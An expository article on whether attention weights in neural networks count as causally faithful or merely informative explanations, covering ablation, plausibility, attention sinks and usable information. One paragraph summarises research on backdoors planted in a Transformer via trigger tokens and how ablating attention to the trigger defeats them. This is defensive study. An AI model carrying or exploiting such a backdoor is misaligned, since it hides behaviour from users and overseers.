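# Attention weights as explanations: causal faithfulness and informativeness

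## What attention weights are and why people read them as explanations

Attention is an operation in neural networks that lets one position of an input draw on information from other positions. The positions are tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and small patches in a picture. For each position, the network computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average over the positions. A token with a weight of 0.6 counts sixty times as much in that average as a token with a weight of 0.01.

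Attention weights are easy to extract from a running model and look like percentages, and researchers have treated them as explanations since 2014. The words with large weights are usually taken to be the ones that made the network answer as it did. This reading can involve two claims. The stronger claim is that the weights are causally faithful, meaning that they show what produced the output. The weaker claim is that they are informative, meaning that they contain traces of the algorithm the network runs, even if the output does not depend on the weights in the way the reading suggests. Evidence against the stronger claim need not count against the weaker one.

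### From scores to a weighted sum

Attention in its present form goes back to a translation system. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and did badly on long sentences. To fix this, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors before each word of the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made this operation the core of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and its version of the formula is the standard one.

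The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what kind of information a position holds, and the value is what the position passes on. Comparing a query with a key means taking their dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

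$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. Dot products tend to grow with d_k, and dividing them by its square root keeps them in a range where training works well. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every weight is positive and the weights for one query sum to 1.

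This example uses the phrase "a dull film" and invented numbers. The keys have length 4, and the square root of that length is 2. The query at "film" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the keys for "a", "dull" and "film" are (0, 0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | (0.090, 0) |
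| dull | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (−2, 1) | (−1.330, 0.665) |
| film | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |

The last column sums to (−1.240, 0.910), which is the attention output at "film". About two thirds of the weight (0.665) falls on "dull", but a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. If the value vector of "dull" were (0, 0), the token would contribute nothing to the sum, even with the same weight.

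The queries at "a" and "dull" produce their own rows of weights in the same way. The rows form a three-by-three matrix called the attention pattern. Many language models use a mask that stops a position from drawing on later ones, so the entries above the matrix's diagonal are zero.

### One attention layer or many

Two kinds of network appear in the debate, and the same word "attention" covers rather different situations in them.

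Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent text classifiers. A recurrent network reads a text in order and carries a running state from word to word. Theirs read each text in both directions and produced one vector h_t, called a hidden state, for each word t. A single attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction:

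$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat{y}=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

where the α_t are the attention weights, θ holds the final layer's learned parameters and σ converts the result into probabilities. There is one set of weights per text, and everything the final layer receives has passed through the weighted average. If attention weights explain outputs anywhere, this looks like a favourable place.

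The hidden state at a word also carries information about other words, which complicates reading attention weights as explanations. Bahdanau and colleagues, whose encoder read the sentence in both directions, noted that each of their vectors contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position. A large weight at one word is therefore a large weight on a summary of the text centred on that word. Jain and Wallace also tested a classifier without recurrence, in which each hidden state h_t depends only on word t. Comparing it with the recurrent classifiers helps to separate the effect of the attention layer from the effect of the earlier mixing of information between words.

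A Transformer has many attention units, called heads, each with its own matrices and attention pattern. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had six encoder layers with one attention layer each and six decoder layers with two. Each attention layer had eight heads, which makes 144 attention patterns for one pair of sentences. Between attention layers are other layers that transform each position separately.

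Each layer adds its result to what was already there, so no head is a bottleneck. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Each reads from the stream, forms its weighted sum of value vectors, passes the sum through another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a token can influence the output through another head, or through the stream itself, whatever weight a given head puts on it. Elhage and colleagues also separate where a head draws information from (its query-key circuit) from what information it moves (its output-value circuit).

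The attention on a word is thus a single number in the recurrent classifier, but in a Transformer it depends on the layer and head, so someone has to choose one of each or average over them. Deeper layers also bring back the mixing problem, since the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes one remedy, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace weight back to the input tokens. Rollout assumes that the weights are the proportions in which token representations mix, which is part of what is in question.

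### Heatmaps and the inference from them

A heatmap shows attention weights as colours or shades of grey. Bahdanau and colleagues printed some of the first, with the English source words along one side, the French output words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. They left the diagonal where the order differs. For example, in the translation of "European Economic Area", the French "zone" had its weight on "Area", two words further on. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such plots show which source positions were "considered more important when generating the target word".

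That is an early and clear statement of the inference, and the attention map matched what a bilingual reader already knows unusually well. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace later quoted the line as the common view in the field but left out that qualification. A classifier that gives one label to a whole review has no such alignment, so readers can't check its attention map against word correspondences they already know.

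Researchers also came to read attention weights as explanations well beyond translation. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a network to caption photographs and overlaid its attention on the picture for each word to visualize what the model "sees". They also used these maps to get an idea of why some captions were wrong. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the Transformer. By 2022 this interpretation was standard enough to appear in a survey. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) described each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others.

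In an example from Jain and Wallace, a classifier gave a score of 0.01, close to the lowest possible, to a review containing the words "what a waste of time". The heatmap highlighted "waste", which shows only that the hidden state at that word had a large coefficient in a sum. Jain and Wallace write that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the score. That conclusion is a claim about what the model would have done if something had been different, and as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it before they looked for other weights that would give the same score.

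### Tests of importance, and two distances

Such claims call for an intervention, in which the experimenter changes some quantity inside the model while it runs and observes the effect on the output. An ablation, or erasure, is an intervention that removes something. Li and colleagues set a unit of the network or a word's vector to zero and measured its importance by the resulting relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer.

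*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) applies ablation to the attention layer. It sets the chosen weights to zero, rescales the others so that they sum to 1 again, and reruns the rest of the classifier. In the example above, erasing "dull" leaves weights of 0.090 and 0.245, which become 0.269 and 0.731 after rescaling, and the weighted sum changes from (−1.240, 0.910) to (0.269, 0.731). Without rescaling, the sum would be (0.090, 0.245). This vector is probably shorter than any the classifier received in training, so its response might be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

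Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes as a token's input representation changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while they computed it. Leave-one-out importance is a cruder measure of how much the output changes when a word is deleted and the model is run on the shortened text. Deleting a word makes a recurrent network recompute every hidden state and attention weight, whereas an ablation at the attention layer leaves the hidden states unchanged, so deletion and ablation can give different results for the same word without either being wrong. Jain and Wallace regard gradient and leave-one-out scores as insufficient for interpreting a network, but used them because it is at least known what these scores mean. They compared the scores with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 for identical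 orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

Two distances recur in these experiments. For outputs, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|$$

It runs from 0 to 1. If a classifier goes from 90% negative and 10% positive to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2. For attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average m:

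$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1\|m]+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2\|m],\qquad \text{KL}[p\|m]=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different positions. Swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" in the example gives about 0.25. A large divergence between weights casts doubt on reading them as causes of the output if the outputs barely differ.

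### Heatmaps as a debugging tool in 2026

People still read attention weights as explanations despite the dispute. Mondal and Jagtap report that the weights are "still widely used as a practical tool for debugging", whatever their causal validity. Much of this work concerns wrong answers. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) includes a case study in which a model had to pick the odd shape out of a picture. The model appeared to recognize the task, but its attention fell on a triangle when the odd one out was a square, and the paper concludes that the misdirected attention led to the error. This is the same inference made in 2014, now stated as a causal claim. Judging from the attention map alone, it is an equally good guess that the model had already selected the triangle for some other reason and the attention followed.

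Making such maps now takes a good deal of processing. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which studies questions whose answers require combining several facts, takes the attention of the first answer token, averages it over each document, and plots how each document's share changes between two experimental conditions. *ViRA* (2026), which studies agents that inspect very large photographs, averages attention over heads and uses only the layers with full attention, 8 of 32 in one model. It then divides the result by the attention the same image receives when the model is asked for a general description, because some patches get high weights whatever the question is. The resulting maps differ between models. On one set of pictures, one model's attention fell on a hoop and its net, while three others' fell on the ball. The proprietary models in the comparison have no maps because outsiders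 can't access their attention.

Some current users are more cautious. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) prints attention maps for a model that classifies diffraction patterns, and calls them useful diagnostics but not direct proofs of mechanism. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) gives a reason for such caution by describing an error that a heatmap would not have revealed. A vision-language model's attention was on a dog, and was more concentrated than in about 85% of the dataset, yet the model answered that the dog had no collar when one was clearly visible.

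Attention maps are better supported as explanations when researchers also change the weights and observe the effect. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are faults an attacker plants during training so that the model gives any input containing a certain trigger a label the attacker chose. They examined 100 images on which such an attack had worked against a Transformer trained on handwritten digits. The trigger tokens received high attention, averaging 0.71. When the researchers set the attention to these tokens to zero, only 3 of the 100 attacks still worked. When they did the same to the other tokens, one at a time, an average of 99.3 still worked. The high weights were a sign of the fault, and the ablation confirmed that the attack depended on attention to the trigger. However, the model was small, and the researchers knew beforehand which tokens to suspect.

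## Causal faithfulness: what makes an explanation true of a model

An explanation of a network's output is causally faithful when it correctly describes the role that a part of the network plays in producing the output. Testing this requires intervening on that part and observing how the output changes. If someone explains a negative review score by the large attention weight on "waste", the explanation is faithful only if reducing that weight would change the score by about as much as the explanation implies.

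"Role" here could mean that a component is necessary for a behaviour or that it is sufficient, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the two separately. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when experimenters remove it. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test sufficiency, experimenters run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, insert the component's activation from a run that had it, and check whether the behaviour returns. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads do the same job, for example, each is sufficient without the other, but removing either one may change nothing. An explanation can therefore be tested only if it specifies which kind of role the component has.

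### Faithful and plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing it with faithfulness and described an imaginary system that has plausibility without faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these heatmaps, because a sensible-looking heatmap signals a correct answer, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. In a more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

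Attention sinks are the opposite case, where a faithful explanation looks wrong. A sink is a position that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other positions, which appears as a bright vertical stripe in the attention pattern. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied sinks in vision transformers, where they fall on a special token or on particular image patches. Some of these sinks have value vectors close to zero. The softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a near-zero value lets the head add almost nothing. Setting such a value to exactly zero hardly changed the network's final representations of the image. Removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive, because the weight then went to positions with ordinary values. The faithful explanation of the bright stripe is therefore that the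 head adds almost nothing at the positions attending to the sink. Someone who expects bright cells to mark the important parts of a picture would probably reject that explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements and human-labelled answers should not be used to test faithfulness. By that standard, the match between Bahdanau and colleagues' translation heatmaps and a bilingual reader's knowledge supports only the heatmaps' plausibility. This is a little harsh, since a network that translates well must use the right source words somehow, but the heatmaps would look just as convincing if the information travelled by another route. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared three kinds of highlighted-text explanation and found a tension between plausibility, measured as agreement with human annotators, and one common measure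 of faithfulness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted text is removed. The tension was clearest for explanations that link pairs of phrases.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found many tests of faithfulness in the literature but no agreed formal definition. They traced the tests to three assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree fitted to a network, is also unfaithful wherever its predictions differ from the network's.

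The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of its decisions should then be similar whenever the inputs and outputs are. Jacovi and Goldberg interpret Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights as relying on this assumption, because Jain and Wallace were looking for a different explanation of the same decision on the same text.

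The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps depend on it because one number per word cannot represent interactions between words, such as the way the effect of "not" in "not bad" depends on the word after it. Erasure tests also depend on it. In these tests, researchers remove the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change, or remove the lowest-scoring words and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg say that they do not necessarily endorse this assumption.

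### Same outputs, different steps

The model assumption is false of ordinary computer programs. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list from left to right and puts each in its place among the numbers before it. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest number it has not yet placed and swaps it into the next position from the front. Both return the same result for every list, but they get there differently:

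| State of the list | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| After step 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After step 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After step 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

"The first step moves the smallest number to the front" is true of selection sort and false of insertion sort. Comparing their outputs cannot reveal this difference, because both return the same sorted list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in internal steps explanatory faithfulness. On their definition, an explanation must predict the activation at each layer of the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a given distribution of inputs to the extent that these predictions match the model's real activations.

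The sorting routines also show a problem with the model assumption. A method that correctly described each routine would give different explanations for two programs that make identical decisions, so under the assumption, it would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reported that the field was using the assumption but did not take a position on whether it was sound. Two networks with the same predictions and different attention patterns may work differently, and if they do, the difference between their heatmaps is not evidence against either heatmap.

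Matching a model's internal steps on ordinary inputs is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Insertion sort and selection sort pass through identical states on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, since nothing needs to move. If all the test lists were already sorted, a description of insertion sort would fit selection sort perfectly. An intervention can distinguish them, such as changing the last number to 0 after step 2, so that both hold 1, 2, 3, 0. Insertion sort then moves the 0 to the front and returns 0, 1, 2, 3, while selection sort, which by then considers only the last two positions, returns 1, 2, 0, 3.

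Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for neural networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Checking an explanation against naturally occurring data shows that it fits what people observe, but they call it causally faithful only if it also holds on data from interventions. They are also wary of matching layer by layer, because a network can spread one computation over several layers, or do in one layer what another network does in three. They instead require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does, within a tolerance that the user chooses.

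### Degrees and tolerances

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Researchers mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and looked for counterexamples to show that a method lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to succeed against every method, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. For example, a method might be faithful enough to be useful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

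An explanation can leave something out without getting it wrong, which weakens the argument from lost information. "This head copies the previous token" omits thousands of learned parameters and could still be exactly true. The theory of causal abstraction, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarizes it, allows for this because it counts a high-level description as correct if intervening on it has the same effects as the corresponding intervention on the network. The better argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is practical, since real explanations of large networks fail on some inputs and a user needs to know how often and where. The graded view is still in use, for example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which applies it to a method that describes a model's internal states in ordinary language.

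A degree needs a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left for others to supply. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses an average:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; i\sim I}\,[\,s(x,i)\,]$$

Here x is an input drawn from a stated distribution D, i is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution I, and s is a bounded score, such as a measure of how well the explanation predicts the effect of i on x. The claim is specific to both distributions, so an explanation that scores 0.95 on film reviews under small changes to the attention might score 0.4 under large changes, or on legal contracts.

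A stricter definition sets a limit on the error for each intervention. It comes from Guide Labs, which trains language models with interpretability built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness for methods that assign relevance scores, and always relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. Their two conditions are agreement and validity. Agreement means that the relevance scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

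$$|\Delta \ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le \xi$$

Here ℓ_y is the logit of output y, the score that the network converts into a probability. Δℓ_y is the change in the logit that experimenters observe when they intervene, and the version with a hat is the change predicted from the relevance scores alone.

The phrase "a dull film" illustrates the inequality. Suppose that the logit for a positive review is the first entry of the attention output at "film", −1.240. Erasing "dull" and rescaling the other weights brings this entry to 0.269, so the observed change is 1.509. Someone who has only the heatmap knows that "dull" holds 66.5% of the weight and might predict that erasing it will remove 66.5% of the logit. This predicts a change of 0.825, which is off by 0.684. Someone who also knows the value vectors can predict a change of 1.330, the amount by which "dull" lowered the sum, which is off by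 0.179. At a tolerance of 0.2, the prediction from weights and values passes and the prediction from weights alone fails. However, predicting a change in the logit from the weights alone requires an added rule, and a different rule could change whether the prediction passes.

An intervention is valid if training covered the altered states it produces, or at least prepared the network for them. Otherwise the network's response may be an extrapolation that has little to do with how it normally works. Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to reconstruct texts with masked words, so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input. Interventions on attention rarely have this advantage. Although tiny weights are common in training, setting a weight of 0.7 to zero can produce a combination of weights and values that never occurred there. Sun has similar reservations about erasing words,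 which may shift the input away from normal text, remove useful context, or test only one kind of dependence.

The validity condition suits a company whose models satisfy it by design, but it is better understood as a condition on tests of an explanation than on the explanation's truth. An explanation of an ordinary network can be correct even if the network was never trained to handle the experiment that would confirm it. Invalid interventions therefore leave open whether the explanation is correct, whereas disagreement under valid interventions counts against it. Madsen and colleagues' fuller definition adds a third requirement, nativeness, which means that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. Attention weights meet this requirement, unlike a justification that a separate text generator writes afterwards.

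### What a heatmap could be faithful to

Heatmaps print attention weights over words, but the weights multiply hidden states, and claims about hidden states are the easiest to defend. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier with two classes, the logit is

$$\ell=\theta\cdot h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

By construction, α_t is the share of hidden state h_t in the average. h_t contributes α_t(θ·h_t) to the logit, where θ·h_t measures how strongly the state favours one class over the other. Two states with equal weights can therefore push the logit in opposite directions. A heatmap of the weights ranks these contributions faithfully only if the θ·h_t are similar in magnitude, and even then it omits their signs. These quantities can all be computed exactly for a given text.

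Claims about words are harder, because a word can affect the output without passing through its own weight. Let x_s be the input vector of word s. Both the hidden states and the weights can depend on it, so by the product rule

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_s}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{\top}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s}+\sum_t (\theta\cdot h_t)\,\frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_s}$$

The word's weight in the heatmap, α_s, multiplies only one term of the left-hand sum. The other terms of that sum are the word's influence through its neighbours' hidden states, and the right-hand sum is its influence on the attention weights. In a classifier without recurrence, the neighbours' terms vanish, but the right-hand sum remains because changing one score changes every weight in a softmax. Jain and Wallace removed that sum from their gradients by holding the weights fixed. α_s is faithful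 to the word's total effect only if everything else in the equation is small or roughly proportional to α_s, which the architecture does not guarantee.

In a transformer, information from a word can travel by even more routes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes two interventions on how information about singular or plural gets from a cue word to a target position that needs it. One sets the target's attention to the cue to zero in all heads of a layer. The other sets every position's attention to the cue to zero. They can have different effects because a third word may pick up the information from the cue and pass it to the target in a later layer. The cue can therefore be decisive even when the target's attention weight on it is low.

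The most demanding claim is that the pattern shows the algorithm, the sequence of steps from input to output. Fesser and colleagues found that two different computations can produce the same bright stripe. Some sinks switch a head off, while others have value vectors of ordinary length and lead the head to add nearly the same vector to every position, which the researchers call broadcasting. In DINOv2-G, a large pretrained vision transformer, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and sent out nearly identical updates.

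The pattern looks alike in both cases, but adding one more measurement tells them apart. Suppose that a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, that the head's output has length at most δ, and that no value vector is longer than V_max. Fesser and colleagues prove that the length of the sink's value vector then satisfies

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output is no longer than 0.05 and no value is longer than 1, then the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.105. A reader who knows that the output is nearly zero can infer that the head is switched off, but the heatmap alone doesn't support that inference. A stripe may still be informative by narrowing the possibilities to these two, but being informative is weaker than being faithful to the algorithm.

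### Can anyone alter attention alone?

All of this assumes that experimenters can intervene on attention cleanly, which Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) deny in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence must come from surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant variables constant. They argue that attention is part of a larger system and depends on a long series of earlier calculations, so altering the weights does not isolate the variable that matters. They conclude that attention can't provide causal explanations at all and recommend looking for non-causal ones. They accept that the experiments undermine attention as an explanation, but not on the grounds that the alternative weights look implausible,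 since an unintuitive causal relationship may still be real.

The claim of impossibility is hard to sustain for the single-layer classifier. Ablating the attention layer, or replacing the attention weights with any others, leaves every hidden state and learned parameter unchanged. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in it with arbitrary precision.

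Grimsley and colleagues may be asking for more than this. In their diagram, a cause D can affect H only through other variables, and they say that D resists surgical intervention because holding those variables constant would block the effect. But an intervention on D has to hold constant the causes that reach H by other routes, while leaving the variables that carry D's effect free to change. If those variables had to be held constant too, nobody could establish that a switch turns on a lamp, since flipping the switch also changes the current in the wire.

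The sink experiments suggest that values and attention can be manipulated separately in a deep network. Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing the sink's value barely affected the sinks that switch a head off but strongly affected the broadcasting ones. Removing the attention to the sink instead disrupted both kinds. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe intervening on attention heads as a key method for causal interpretability.

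Head ablation is easy to get wrong. Each attention layer in GPT-2 places its heads' outputs side by side and then mixes them with a single matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports on existing code that was meant to remove one head but zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing. That slice contains contributions from all the heads. The correct intervention zeroes the head's output before the mixing.

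Part of the objection still applies to single weights. The weights for one query sum to 1, so lowering one while keeping the others fixed breaks the sum. Rescaling restores the sum but changes the other weights, and the masks in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* leave the sum below 1. The whole row for one query is therefore the smallest unit an experimenter can change without affecting other weights, if the network is still to receive a proper set of attention weights.

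The objection is also right that changing the attention weights alone does not reproduce what would have happened if the word had been different. An experiment that changes the word, however, no longer measures the effect of attention alone.

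## Informativeness: what it means to carry traces of an algorithm

An attention pattern is informative about a target if seeing the pattern helps an observer predict the target better. How informative it is depends on the target and on the observer's background knowledge and ability to compute. Informativeness does not depend on whether the model uses the pattern, so a pattern can be informative even if replacing it with any other pattern would leave the model's output unchanged.

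An observer who wants to identify a model's algorithm has to rely on traces. A trace is a regularity in something observable, such as an attention pattern, that depends on which algorithm the model runs.

### A pattern that carries 0.40 bits

Information theory measures uncertainty about a target Y by its entropy H(Y), in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a pattern X and the target is the average amount by which seeing the pattern reduces that uncertainty:

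$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose that a model runs either algorithm A or algorithm B, and that both are equally likely. Under A, one of its heads produces a peaked pattern, with nearly all the weight on one position, 90% of the time. Under B, it does so 20% of the time. The pattern is otherwise flat. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after seeing a peaked pattern is

$$P(A\mid\text{peaked})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx0.82$$

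A flat pattern lowers the probability of A to about 0.11. The table lists the four possible cases. The last column is log₂(p/0.5), where p is the observer's new probability for the true algorithm and 0.5 is the old one.

| True algorithm | Pattern | Share of cases | New probability of the true algorithm | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peaked | 45% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| A | flat | 5% | 0.11 | −2.17 |
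| B | peaked | 10% | 0.18 | −1.46 |
| B | flat | 40% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The average gain, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.40 bits, which is the mutual information. An observer who always picks the more likely algorithm is right 85% of the time, up from 50%. In the other 15% of cases, the pattern makes the observer more confident in the wrong algorithm.

The 82% depends on the starting assumptions. If only one model in ten ran A, a peaked pattern would raise the probability of A to 33%. If there were a third algorithm, as common as the others and with peaked patterns 90% of the time, the figure for A would be 45%. A researcher can estimate the 90% and 20% rates only from models whose algorithms are already known, either because someone built the models to run those algorithms or because interventions revealed them.

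More heatmaps may not help much either. If each heatmap were an independent draw, three peaked ones would raise the probability of A to 99%. But if the 90% means that nine in ten models running A have a head that is peaked on every input, a second heatmap from the same model adds no evidence for A.

### What an observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which can make it a poor guide to what anyone could learn in practice. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

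Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) that any method in V achieves when it sees X. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

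Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible method. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, usable information reduces to an unnormalized version of R², the share of variance explained. V must also allow the observer to ignore X, so usable information is never negative on average. The score for a single case can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, and two rows of the table above are examples.

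Computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes it far more useful to a reader. Mutual information does not measure this gain, because by the data processing inequality, no function of X can have more mutual information with Y than X itself has.

A heatmap of attention weights can be useful because it gives people the result of a calculation they cannot do in their heads. The model computes the weights from its input, so an observer with the input, the model's parameters and unlimited time could work them out and would learn nothing from seeing them.

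Attention weights that are informative to one observer may not be informative to another. A classifier trained on all 144 of a base Transformer's attention patterns might extract a great deal of information from them, even if a person looking at one pattern would learn very little. Experiments that pass trained weights to another model therefore measure what that kind of model can use.

A practical advantage of usable information is that researchers can estimate it from a finite sample. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size if the predictive family is not too complex. But the estimate is specific to a distribution of data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that it assumes the data used to find the best predictor and the data used to test it come from the same distribution.

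### The data, the output and the algorithm

Attention patterns could be informative about at least three targets: the data, the model's output and the algorithm.

Bahdanau and colleagues' translation heatmaps were informative about the data. Someone who knew no French could have used them to work out that "zone" corresponds to "Area".

Anyone who saw "waste" highlighted in Jain and Wallace's heatmap of the review would guess a low score, but they would probably guess the same from the review alone. A measure of how informative the weights are about the output should therefore capture what they add for someone who already has the text. This is the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|T), where T is the text. In practice, it means comparing an observer who has the text and the weights with one who has only the text.

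The algorithm is the hardest target, partly because researchers disagree about when two networks run the same one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles. The paper describes two ways to add numbers represented this way. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention can do. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points and determines which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

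Zhong and colleagues trained networks with ordinary attention, with constant attention and with mixtures of the two. Networks with constant attention tended to learn Pizza, and as the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed sharply to Clock. This change happened at a higher share in wider networks. If this is right, how much a network's attention varies is a good clue to its algorithm, especially for an observer who also knows the network's width.

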